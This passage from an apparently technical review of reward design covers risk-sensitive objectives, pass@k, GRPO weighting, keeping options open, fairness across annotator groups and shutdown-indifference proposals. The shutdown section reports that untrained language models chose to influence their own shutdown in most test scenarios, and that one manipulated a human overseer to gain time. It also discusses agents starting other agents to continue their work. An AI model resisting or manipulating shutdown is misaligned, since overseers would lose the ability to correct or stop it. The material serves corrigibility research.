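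Chaudhary and colleagues also report that the risk-averse model did better than the ordinary one across all prompts. A different attitude to risk cannot explain this, because no policy has a higher average than the one that maximises the average. Either ordinary training had not reached its optimum, or the risk-averse model had moved further from the reference model, as its higher perplexity suggests. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on hard cases helps, but weaker evidence that CVaR is a better goal.

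Liu and colleagues train one model that takes α as an input, so that users can choose a level of caution without retraining. A small network uses α to mix five sets of adjustments to the model's attention weights, adding about 1% to its parameters. Another network predicts the threshold η for each prompt and α. They apply CVaR to the responses to a single prompt, using a score that includes the KL penalty.

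With this choice, the value of α should in theory make no difference. At the policy p* that is optimal for ordinary training with a KL penalty, every response to a prompt has the same penalised score, so CVaR equals the average. No policy has a higher average, and CVaR never exceeds the average, so p* is optimal for every α. Any effect that α has in practice must come from incomplete training or from limits on what the network can represent.

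The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model. In the table, the models with fixed α come from Chaudhary and colleagues' method, and higher scores are better.

| Model | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
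| Trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Separate model for each α | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One model with α as input | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The single model nearly matches the separate ones, even though its training did not include α = 0.2 or 0.8. An independent language-model judge also rated the two approaches about equally. But the harmlessness results show little need for an adjustable α, because the model trained at the stricter 0.1 beat the one trained at 0.9 even on the worst 80% of responses. There may be a trade-off on the film reviews, where training at 0.9 gave the better score on the worst 80%, but the gap was only 0.10 and the standard deviation across five training runs was about 0.25.

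### Training for the best of several attempts

Some measures reward risk. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct, and max@k is the average score of the best of k attempts. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes both as risk-seeking. It compares two policies with average scores of 6 and 5. If only the better of two attempts counts, the averages are 6 and 7.5, so the second policy ranks higher. These figures would result if the first policy always scored 6 and the second scored 10 or 0 with equal probability.

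The agent does better still by mixing the two policies. If it uses the safe policy in 20% of attempts and the gamble in the rest, the better of two attempts averages 7.6. No fixed score for single attempts can make a mixture better than both of its parts, so max@2 has an expressivity gap. Designers can close the gap by scoring sets of attempts. The simplest method gives every attempt in a set the score of the best one, but poor attempts then earn credit for appearing beside a good one, a problem Zhang and colleagues call hitchhiking. They avoid it by calculating how much each attempt is likely to raise the maximum.

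Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, illustrate the risk with a one-dimensional problem. An action x earns x² if it is between 0 and 1, and nothing otherwise, so the reward drops from 1 to 0 just past the best action. The policy picks x from a bell curve of fixed width, and training moves the centre. As k grows, the optimal centre moves closer to the drop. A larger share of attempts then earns nothing, but the best of the k attempts is likelier to land just below 1.

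Rewarding the best of several attempts suits mathematics problems, where a verifier can discard the failures. It is dangerous for an agent whose actions have lasting effects. If the agent deletes a database on its fourth attempt, succeeding on the fifteenth does not restore it.

For a single prompt with a pass/fail score, pass@k raises no such difficulty. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

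pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

which rises with p. It therefore ranks policies exactly as accuracy does. The two measures can disagree only when averaged over several prompts. Suppose one policy solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, while another solves them 50% and 40% of the time. The first has the higher average accuracy, 50% against 45%. But its average pass@8 is 78%, against 99% for the second. Pass@k may be risk-seeking about attempts, but across prompts it prefers success to be spread evenly.

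*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains how training on pass@k can lower accuracy. For each prompt, the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of accuracy multiplied by k(1−p)^(k−1), where p is the model's chance of solving the prompt, so prompts the model rarely solves get the most weight. Every prompt shares the same network, so an update that helps one may harm another. If updates that help the hard prompts mostly harm the rest, the extra weight can make the total update raise pass@k while lowering accuracy.

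Walder and Karkhanis measured such a trade-off on competition mathematics. Training Gemma2-9B for pass@8 instead of single attempts lowered the share of problems it solved on the first attempt from 22.2% to 20.7%, but raised the share it solved within 16 attempts from 42.6% to 48.4%. For Llama3.1-8B, the first share fell from 51.2% to 48.6% and the second rose from 56.8% to 61.9%. They found that changing k, the number of attempts in pass@k, during training can improve both measures.

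### The curve that GRPO adds

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also bends the objective, into the arcsine curve mentioned earlier. The derivation is short. For a pass/fail score r with pass rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). In a large group, the average update is therefore

E[(r − p)·∇ log π] / √(p(1−p)).

Since probabilities add up to 1, E[∇ log π] is zero, so the p in the bracket has no effect on average. The rest of the numerator, E[r·∇ log π], is ∇p. The update is therefore ∇p/√(p(1−p)). By the chain rule, this is the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p), whose derivative with respect to p is 1/√(p(1−p)).

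Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive this as one case of a general result. Each common way of weighting responses corresponds to maximising the average of some rising function h(p) over prompts. Plain policy gradients use p itself, and training only on the correct responses comes close to log p. The slope of h determines how much a small gain in the pass rate counts:

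| Current pass rate | Accuracy | Pass@8 | log p | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 7.5 | 100 | 10 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.8 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.06 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | under 0.001 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 1 | under 0.001 | 1.0 | 10 |

Under GRPO's curve, raising a pass rate from 90% to 99% counts more than twice as much as raising one from 50% to 60%, although it adds slightly less to average accuracy.

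There is no obvious reason to want this. Davis and Recht note that algorithm designers usually justify such weights as a way to reduce noise. They say they are "not sure" why the arcsine would be a good choice, and see no reason to prefer any h to p itself. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the arcsine curve as a classical transformation that statisticians use to stabilize the variance of proportions. It also discusses a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division.

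The formula is exact only for very large groups, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that smaller groups add noise. For a group of 32 responses, Davis and Recht's finite-group formula implies that the weight never exceeds √31, or about 5.6. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that GRPO has the arcsine objective only when it samples prompts uniformly. A developer who shows the model more prompts of medium difficulty to save computing time is therefore also changing the objective.

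If the network could solve every prompt, all these objectives would have the same optimum, a pass rate of 100% everywhere. The curve matters when the network has to do worse on some prompts to do better on others, or when training stops early. Developers can then choose the curve deliberately. Davis and Recht give a method for any smooth h. For each response, they count the number s of correct responses among the other M − 1 in its group, and make the weight for a correct response exceed the weight for an incorrect one by h′(s/(M−1)).

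## Keeping options open

People care about what an agent leaves possible as well as what it does. A user who asks a coding agent to free up disk space may not mind if it deletes an old folder, as long as they could get the folder back. They may never want it back, so a record of what happened may not show whether they could have recovered it.

### Rewards that depend on the environment's dynamics

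Skalse and Abate define a modal reward,

R◇(s, a, T),

which depends on the environment's transition function T, the rule that gives the probability of each next state, as well as on the state and action. For instance, the agent might earn 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which it cannot return to the start.

They prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies in the same order as the modal reward. One such reward is r(s,a) = R◇(s,a,T) with T held fixed. In the example, this means listing every state with no way back and giving each one −1. But no single ordinary reward gives the same order as the modal reward in every environment, unless the modal reward is "vacuous".

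The second half is true by definition, because Skalse and Abate define a vacuous modal reward as one that some ordinary reward matches in every environment. Some useful goals fall outside that definition, as the robot with the locking doors shows. Suppose the designer wants the robot to go to the far room and stay there, but only if it could come back. Going to the far room produces the same trajectory in both buildings, and so does waiting at the entrance. Any ordinary reward therefore ranks the two policies the same way in both buildings, but the designer wants opposite rankings.

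Skalse and Abate argue that the first half is little help to designers, because much of the point of reinforcement learning is to set tasks in environments that nobody knows in advance. They also argue that modal goals are useful when a simulator understates some danger, because an agent that learned to avoid states close to an unsafe one will cope better in the real world than an agent that learned to avoid only the unsafe states.

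Skalse and Abate sketch a way to learn such goals. The agent keeps a running estimate V(s) of how well it could do some side task from state s, such as returning to the start, and its main reward depends on that estimate. If the designer multiplies the reward by tanh(V), which is zero when V is zero, the agent earns nothing once it can no longer return to the start. To keep the agent away from danger, the designer can instead subtract from the reward an estimate of how quickly the agent could reach an unsafe state. Skalse and Abate did not implement the method, and they warn that an agent pursuing its main reward may seldom visit the states where it would learn what else it could do.

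### The deleted folder

Suppose two coding agents work on different projects. Each lists the files, deletes an identical old folder and reports how much space it has freed. Only one project has a nightly backup of the folder, and neither agent checks the backup settings. The two trajectories are identical, so any score based only on the trajectory is the same for both, even though only one user can undo the deletion.

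More information would let a judge tell the two cases apart. If an agent lists the backups before deleting anything, the result becomes part of the trajectory and the score can depend on it. Otherwise, the training system can inspect the sandbox, the isolated computer in which the agent works. The most direct way is to copy the sandbox after the run, try to restore the folder in the copy, and compare the files with the originals. This tests whether the folder can be restored, so the judge doesn't have to infer it from the trajectory.

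Inspecting the sandbox makes less difference to training than one might expect, because the agent did not know about the backup when it acted. Suppose a deletion is worth 1 if the user can undo it and −20 if not, and leaving the folder alone is worth 0. If 90% of projects have backups, deleting without checking for one is worth 0.9·1 − 0.1·20 = −1.1 on average. A trajectory score can give −1.1 to every unchecked deletion, which produces the same average across all projects as a judge that inspects each sandbox and awards 1 or −20.

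This holds generally. Let h stand for everything about the environment that the trajectory omits, including its dynamics, and let v(ξ,h) be the true value of run ξ in that environment. Define the trajectory score

f(ξ) = E[v(ξ,h) | ξ],

the average value over the environments that could have produced ξ. The probabilities in this average do not depend on the policy, because the agent chooses its tokens from the context alone, whatever h may be. The expected value of f therefore equals the expected value of v for every policy. So for a fixed mix of environments, a trajectory score can rank all policies correctly even when the goal is modal, as long as the designer judges policies by their average value over runs and the trajectory includes everything the agent saw.

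The score still can't distinguish the two projects, but an agent that hasn't looked at the backups can't treat the projects differently either. The designer needs a good prediction, given the trajectory, of whether the user could undo the deletion. Inspecting sandboxes during training makes even that prediction unnecessary, since the training algorithm averages the results itself.

### Environments the judge has not seen

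The prediction depends on the mix of environments, which can change. The table adds a third option, in which the agent takes a penalty of 0.05 to check for a backup and deletes the folder only if it finds one.

| What the agent does | Average value if 90% of projects have backups | Average value if 99% do |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the folder | 0 | 0 |
| Deletes it without checking | −1.1 | 0.79 |
| Checks first | 0.85 | 0.94 |

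Suppose a developer fits a judge to projects of which 99% have backups, then uses it where only 90% do. The judge will still rank an unchecked deletion above leaving the folder, though that order is now wrong. This is a practical example of the second half of Skalse and Abate's theorem. But checking first is the best policy at both rates, and it remains the best until more than 99.75% of projects have backups. A score that rewards the check will therefore transfer to new environments much better than one that relies on an average risk.

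Checking for a backup can also mislead the agent. Suppose the backup is a mirror, which a nightly job updates to match the disk. The agent finds a copy of the folder and deletes the original, and that night the job deletes the copy. A judge that has seen only backups that keep old versions would give this run full marks. Restoring the folder right after the run would not reveal the mistake, because the copy would still be there. The training system would have to keep the copied sandbox running until after the nightly job, or the judge would have to know how the job works.

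Giving the judge the backup program's settings makes its score a modal reward, because the dynamics are one of its inputs. The theorem does not rule out a single judge of this kind that works in all environments. The judge may be wrong about what the settings imply, but that is a proxy error, not an expressivity gap. A language-model judge was probably trained on text about many backup programs, which should help with common software but will help less with a company's private systems. Some actions cannot be tested by trying to undo them in a sandbox. If an agent emails a confidential file to a customer, no copy of the agent's computer can show whether the customer will keep it.

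### Penalties for closing off options

Researchers have also tried to discourage agents from closing off options in general, without listing what they should not break. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which compares the state after the agent's action with a baseline, such as the state that would have followed had the agent done nothing. It measures how much harder each possible state is to reach than it would be from the baseline, and the penalty is the average of these losses.

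If reachability is γⁿ, where n is the fewest steps needed to reach a state, the state with the folder in place has a reachability of 1 under the baseline. With γ = 0.95 and a backup that takes three steps to restore, deleting the folder lowers this to 0.86. With no backup, deleting the folder lowers it to 0.

Attainable utility preservation, which Alex Turner and colleagues published in 2020, uses a set of auxiliary rewards in place of individual states. The agent receives a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could earn those rewards, compared with doing nothing. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, so it can also discourage an agent from acquiring abilities that its task does not require, such as administrator access.

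Both penalties are modal rewards, because they depend on what the agent could do next. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that both measure options by what the agent can do. If only the agent has the password to the backup, either penalty for deleting the folder is small, even though the user can no longer get the files without the agent's help.

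### Measuring what people can still achieve

An earlier paper, Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measures options from the human side. Its method does not try to learn what a particular person wants. It considers a wide range of goals that the person might have, each represented by a set of states, and estimates the probability V(g) that they would achieve goal g if they pursued it. The person's power, in bits, is

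W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals and ζ is greater than 1, usually 2.

Suppose a user might want to do one of four things tomorrow, two of which require the deleted folder. If the backup is reliable, the user can do any of the four, so W = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If there is no backup, W is 1 bit. If restoring works half the time, the sum is 2 + 2·0.25 = 2.5, and W is about 1.3 bits. The exponent makes a 50% chance count only a quarter as much as a certainty, which gives the agent a reason to make the user's options dependable.

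The agent's reward combines everyone's power in a way that protects the weakest. In its simplest form it is −Σ 2^(−W), summed over people, where W is a person's power in bits. Two people with 2 bits each give a reward of −0.5. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, the total is the same but the reward falls to −1.06.

Heitzig and Potham also model people as expecting the worst action that the agent has not ruled out. The agent can therefore raise its reward by making commitments, such as promising to respond to certain commands in certain ways. They argue that the agent would also accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. They base these predictions on stylised situations, and their 2026 paper leaves empirical tests to a companion paper.

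The objective goes beyond Skalse and Abate's modal rewards by calculating V(g) using the agent's own future policy. It does this because a user's chance of getting the folder back tomorrow may depend on whether the agent will help. The reward therefore changes as the agent learns, so the simple construction of an ordinary reward for one environment no longer works. Heitzig and Potham deal with this by working backwards from the final states, or by approximating the result with reinforcement learning. Either way, the method needs a model of how the environment works and how people behave in it, which would be very hard to build for an agent with internet access.

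The choice of goals matters too. Splitting "use the folder" into ten separate goals would make the folder count for more without changing anything for the user. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the goals from what language models have learned about people in general. Even with a good list, the formula weights harmful and harmless goals equally, and the only restraint is that harming other people may reduce their power.

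### Indifference to shutdown

Developers have particular reason to protect their ability to switch an agent off. An agent that earns more reward by working longer has an incentive to prevent shutdown. Elliott Thornley's POST-Agents Proposal would remove this incentive by training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. In this proposal, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. The agent must therefore choose at random between trajectories of different lengths, and no fixed trajectory score can make this the only optimal behaviour.

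In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) designed a reward for this purpose and tested it in small grid worlds. In one simple example, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before it shuts down, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect a coin worth 4. If the reward is the coin's value, the agent should always press the button. If the reward is instead that value divided by the most the agent could have collected in a run of the same length, both choices earn 1. But then every policy that collects the best coin for its chosen length is optimal, including one that always delays shutdown.

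To break the tie, the agent goes through the same grid world many times. The reward for a coin in run i is

λ^(N − (i−1)/k) · c/m,

where N is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of available lengths, c is the value of the coin, m is the most the agent could collect at that length, and λ is a constant below 1, such as 0.9. In the second run, repeating the first run's length multiplies the reward by 0.95, and switching multiplies it by 1.05. If the agent presses the button with probability p each time, its expected reward in the second run is

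0.95·(p² + (1−p)²) + 1.05·2p(1−p),

which is highest when p is one half.

Because the reward depends on earlier runs, it must be a score for a series of runs, like the paired score for tabs and spaces, rather than for a single trajectory. The agent must not remember the earlier runs, or it could alternate between lengths without choosing at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes expected reward over the series chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible at each length.

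#### From random choices to accepting shutdown

An agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown would not be safe, so the proposal relies on a further argument about situations where shutdown is a matter of chance. Thornley (2025) proves that an agent that has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, and also meets certain other conditions, will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

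Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of early shutdown, and would score 2 if that happens and 6 if it doesn't. Resisting shutdown would cut the chance to 10%, but the effort would lower those scores to 1 and 5. The expected score would rise from 4 to 4.6, so an agent that maximises expected score would resist. Thornley's agent would prefer not to, because resisting lowers its score whether or not it is shut down early.

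In the coin example, an indifferent agent that chooses each run length half the time collects 3 coins on average, while one that always delays shutdown collects 4. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that the tests measure performance relative to the length of the run, so both agents score as equally useful. Thornley and colleagues chose this measure deliberately, because collecting the most coins would require a preference for longer runs.

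A defender of the proposal concedes that these preferences also allow an agent to start other agents to carry on its work, if doing so looks useful no matter when the agent is shut down. But the defender argues that the agent would not give up anything to hide what it was doing merely to avoid an earlier shutdown, so people would probably notice and could intervene.

#### Tests on language models

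Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied the method to larger networks and to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. A later post with the same title describes training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 written scenarios. Each scenario offered a good and a bad option for a short run and another such pair for a long run. The researchers then tested the models on 500 new scenarios of this kind, and on 500 where the model could give something up to make a longer run more likely.

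| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Scenarios where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0% |

The last two rows are more important because they cover choices between gambles, which were absent from training. In all 500 of these scenarios, influencing shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length. A model that simply maximised the expected score would therefore have influenced shutdown every time, so the untrained models' choices can be explained without assuming an error in the score.

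Results in the control scenarios were more mixed. When influencing shutdown also raised the score at each length, Thornley's theory implies that the model should influence it. Qwen mostly did, but Llama had become less likely to, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid such options whatever their effect. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model influenced a human overseer to gain time 91% of the time before training and 47% after.

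All these figures come from multiple-choice questions, where the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to each labelled answer. The models had no tools and faced no real shutdown. The results are fairly good evidence that training on a score over many runs can teach a language model a pattern that carries over to new written scenarios. They are much weaker evidence about what an agent would do halfway through a long task on a real server, where nobody has listed the options.

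## Fairness across users

Fairness can mean giving proper weight to users who want different things, or giving equally good help to users who want the same thing. Both are hard to capture with a trajectory score, for different reasons.

### Combining users who disagree

Suppose a model has to choose one of three answers to a question. Group A makes up 80% of its users and group B the other 20%.

| Answer | Value to A | Value to B | Average over users | Value to the worse-off group |
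|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Maximising the average picks answer 1. A designer who wants to do as well as possible by the worse-off group would pick answer 3.

A weighted sum can also pick answer 3. If group A has weight w and group B has weight 1 − w, the answers score w, 1 − w and 0.6, so answer 3 wins whenever w is between 0.4 and 0.6. But the range that works depends on the available answers. Suppose the answers to another question are worth (1, 0), (0, 0.2) and (0.18, 0.18) to the two groups. The worst-off rule again picks the third answer, but a weighted sum now picks it only if w is between 0.1 and 0.18, so no single weight works for both questions.

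The designer must also decide whether the rule applies to each question or to each group's average over all questions. If the two questions are equally common, compromising on both gives each group an average of 0.39. Giving group B its favourite answer to the first question and group A its favourite to the second gives each group an average of 0.5. Any w between 0.18 and 0.4 produces the second result. As with other concave goals, some set of weights always makes the best policy optimal, though worse policies may tie with it.

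Weights that make the right policy optimal still don't reproduce the worst-off rule's ranking of the other policies. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several average rewards only if a fixed weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. Two policies that give every group the same average must tie, so the single reward's expected value J can depend on the outcome distribution only through the group averages. J is also linear in the outcome distribution, so it must be a weighted sum of the group averages, plus a constant. This argument applies to trajectory scores as well as to Markov rewards. Either can reproduce the worst-off rule's ranking only if the same group is worst off under every policy, in which case the designer can train for that group.

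The theorem resembles one that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that a society and each of its members have utility functions, and that the society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. He proved that the society's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, though neither his theorem nor Skalse and Abate's determines the weights. His theorem covers finitely many outcomes and every lottery over them, whereas theirs allows infinitely many trajectories and covers only the lotteries that some policy can produce.

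In 1967 another economist, Peter Diamond, objected that a lottery can be fairer than any of its outcomes. If two people have an equal claim to something they can't share, tossing a coin for it seems better than giving it to either of them. A weighted sum can't rank the coin toss above both outcomes. Defenders of Harsanyi reply that if a fair procedure matters, it belongs in the description of the outcome. That reply is practical for an agent that can call a random-number generator.

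A designer can also avoid weights by scoring each answer by its value to the group that likes it least, which gives 0, 0 and 0.6 in the table. This is consistent with the theorem because the score is not a function of the group averages. The method suits an answer that everyone will read, such as a public notice. It is too strict for private conversations, where a user in group A would lose an answer worth 1 because of people who will never see it.

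### What pooled comparisons measure

Developers seldom know how much each group values each answer. They usually have choices between pairs of answers, pooled from many annotators. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything, such as an annotator's identity, that affects these choices but is not an input to the reward model.

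"Distributional Preference Learning" gives the hypothetical example of a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits most users slightly, but some low-income students never find out how they could afford college.

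Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if every pair of answers is equally likely to come up for comparison, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating each of the others. In the three-answer example, if the annotators mirror the user population and always choose the answer they value more, answer 1 wins 80% of its comparisons, answer 3 wins 50% and answer 2 wins 20%. If answer 3's value to group A rose from 0.6 to 0.95, its average value would rise to 0.88, the highest of the three, but no annotator would change any choice.

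Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such data. Pooled comparisons give the right order if people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every answer and a few technical conditions hold. This assumption fails for the Pell Grant because opinions about it differ far more than opinions about most other content.

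The winner under the Borda count can also depend on answers that nobody ranks first. Suppose 60% of annotators rank X above Y above Z, and the rest rank Y above Z above X. X beats each of the other answers 60% of the time. Y beats X 40% of the time and Z every time, so its average is 70% and it gets the highest score. Without Z in the data, X would have won. The majority could also make X win by falsely claiming to prefer Z to Y, which would lower Y's average to 40%.

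#### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much these errors can reduce users' average utility. Each user in their model has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, with a constant κ times the utility as each answer's score. A larger κ makes users choose the answer with higher utility more reliably. At κ = 5, a user chooses an ideal answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time. A training method's distortion is the highest average utility any allowed policy could reach divided by the average utility the method reaches, for the population where this ratio is largest.

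With one comparison per user and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2)·(1 + e^−κ)/(1 − e^−κ),

which is about 2.5 at κ = 5. The proof uses a small group with strong preferences. Suppose 9.2% of users value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 90.8% value the special answer at 0 and everything else at 0.04. Every answer then wins half its comparisons against every other. The special answer has an average utility of 0.092 and the rest have 0.036, but the comparisons contain no information about which answer is special.

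Nash learning from human feedback achieves this best possible guarantee. It searches for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in more than half of comparisons on average. That policy may have to be a random mixture, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the method can reach some targets that no fixed score makes uniquely optimal.

Training with a single reward model and a limit on KL divergence can do much worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially in κ. In a version of Gölz and colleagues' example with κ = 5, 97% of users value answers a, b and c at 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 3% value only b, at 1. If nearly all the comparisons involving a or b are against c, b wins 3.6% of its comparisons and a wins 3.2%, so b gets a higher score. If the reference model almost never produces c, the KL limit can effectively restrict training to a and b. Training then favors b, whose average utility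 is 0.03, over a, whose average is 0.19.

If the designer wants to maximise average utility, these failures are proxy errors rather than expressivity gaps, because a score equal to each answer's average utility would rank every policy correctly. The same is true of a failure described in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, which treats principles such as helpfulness and low toxicity as the voters. A reward model fitted to their pooled votes can prefer a response that is both less helpful and more toxic, which a positively weighted sum of helpfulness and low toxicity would never do. The paper finds that more flexible polynomial reward models can fail in the same way, and that spreading comparisons evenly over the range of possible responses prevents the failure.

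### Training for the worst-off group

Developers can at least find out where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models to predict a range of utilities for each response instead of one number. They tested this on a dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, but the reward model's input didn't include which criterion was used. In one version of the method, the responses explained 41% of the variation in utility on the combined data, compared with 63% and 53% on the separate halves, so the method detected the hidden disagreement.

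They then scored each response near the bottom of its predicted range and tested the reward model on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. It scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 13.4% of these prompts, compared with 32.1% when it used the middle of the range and 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. This cautious score is still a fixed trajectory score. It resembles scoring an answer by the group that likes it least, so it gives the strongest objectors great influence.

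Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train directly for the worst-off group:

1. Sort the annotators into clusters. Each annotator joins the cluster whose reward model best predicts their choices, and each reward model then trains on its own cluster's choices. Repeat until the clusters settle.
2. Find the cluster whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest average score.
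3. Update the policy to raise that score, with a KL penalty, and return to step 2.

The last two steps apply the adaptive group weights described earlier.

The main experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model, and GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with different preferences. In the table, accuracy is how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices. The win rate is how often GPT-4, using that group's preferences, rated the trained model's answer above the original model's.

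| Training data, majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

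Even at 2:1, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices no better than chance, and the trained model served the minority worse than the untrained one did. MaxMin-RLHF gave both groups a clear gain. However, Chakraborty and colleagues describe clustering annotators from an evenly split population, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 baseline, over which the minority gained 8 percentage points. Each win rate comes from only 50 prompts, so its standard error is about 7 points. In two other pairs of groups, MaxMin-RLHF improved the minority's results over the 1:1 baseline by only 2 to 3 points.

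A Bradley–Terry model's fit depends only on the differences between its scores, so adding 10 to every score in group B's reward model would fit B's choices equally well. It would also make group A look worse off, and the policy would then be trained to benefit A. More data would not solve this problem, because someone has to choose a zero point for each group's scores before the method can identify the worst-off group.

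Group-robust preference optimisation, which Ramesh and colleagues published in 2024, avoids this choice. It adapts DPO to give more weight to whichever group currently has the largest training loss, and loss has a natural zero. (Its abbreviation, GRPO, is also used for the more common group relative policy optimisation.) But a group can have a large loss without being neglected. If its members split evenly on every question, no model can reduce their average loss below ln 2, or about 0.69, and the method may keep adding weight to the group even when its loss can fall no further.

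#### Giving each group its own answer

If the model knows which group a user belongs to, it can give answer 1 to group A and answer 2 to group B in the original example. Everyone then gets a value of 1, and the conflict disappears. An ordinary score can express this goal if it takes the user's group as an input.

Most people belong to several groups, though, and separate training for every combination would leave little data for each. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) instead keep one mixture of answers for each group. For each new user, their algorithm combines the mixtures of that user's groups, collects one comparison from the user, and uses it to update all those groups. The final policy is the average of the policies from all rounds. Apart from sampling error, it gives each group the same worst-case distortion that Nash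 learning guarantees only for the population as a whole. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of users from the group, so small groups need a large total sample. When nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1, meaning no loss.

They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. They measured distortion as the value of the best single mixture for a group divided by the value the group received. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Serving the four coffees equally often, with no training, gave 1.12. Nash learning raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups. In a second test, a language model playing different people rated six answers to "Why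 is the sky blue?", and their method scored 1.07 while Nash learning scored 1.36.

Both tests used a short list of options, and neither trained a language model. The researchers also picked the groups partly because their tastes differed, which favours a method that can tell the groups apart. The results show that one policy for everyone can leave some groups worse off than no training would, but they don't show how often this happens with chatbots.

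### Values without a common scale

All these methods need a way to compare one person's gains with another's. Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each annotator's prices by their standard deviation. This puts the prices on one scale, but it treats an annotator who cares deeply about most answers the same as one who hardly cares. They can accept this because they are trying to learn the developer's preferences, not to weigh users against each other.

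*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that even one person's values may not fit on a single scale. Suppose someone asks whether to report a friend's misconduct. One draft answer stresses loyalty and another stresses honesty, and the person thinks neither is better. If the two were equally good, slightly improving the wording of the first would make it better than the second, but many people would still say that neither is better. No assignment of numbers fits both judgements, because the answers would need equal scores before and after the improvement, which raises only the first answer's score.

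A model can pick an answer without ranking it above the alternatives, although a common reply is that the model has to say something and whatever it says shows which answer it ranks highest. A designer could accept both drafts and reject any draft that is worse than one of them in every respect. A fixed score can do this for single answers by giving all the acceptable ones the same top score. The score cannot distinguish incomparable answers from equally good ones, but this does not change which answers are optimal.

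Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that reward learning is suitable only for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values. They would instead align each system with standards that the people affected have negotiated for its role, such as the role of a good assistant. Training towards such a standard would still require testing whether responses meet it, which a judge could do by scoring them against written criteria. Their objection therefore applies more strongly to deriving the score from pooled preferences than to using a score at all.

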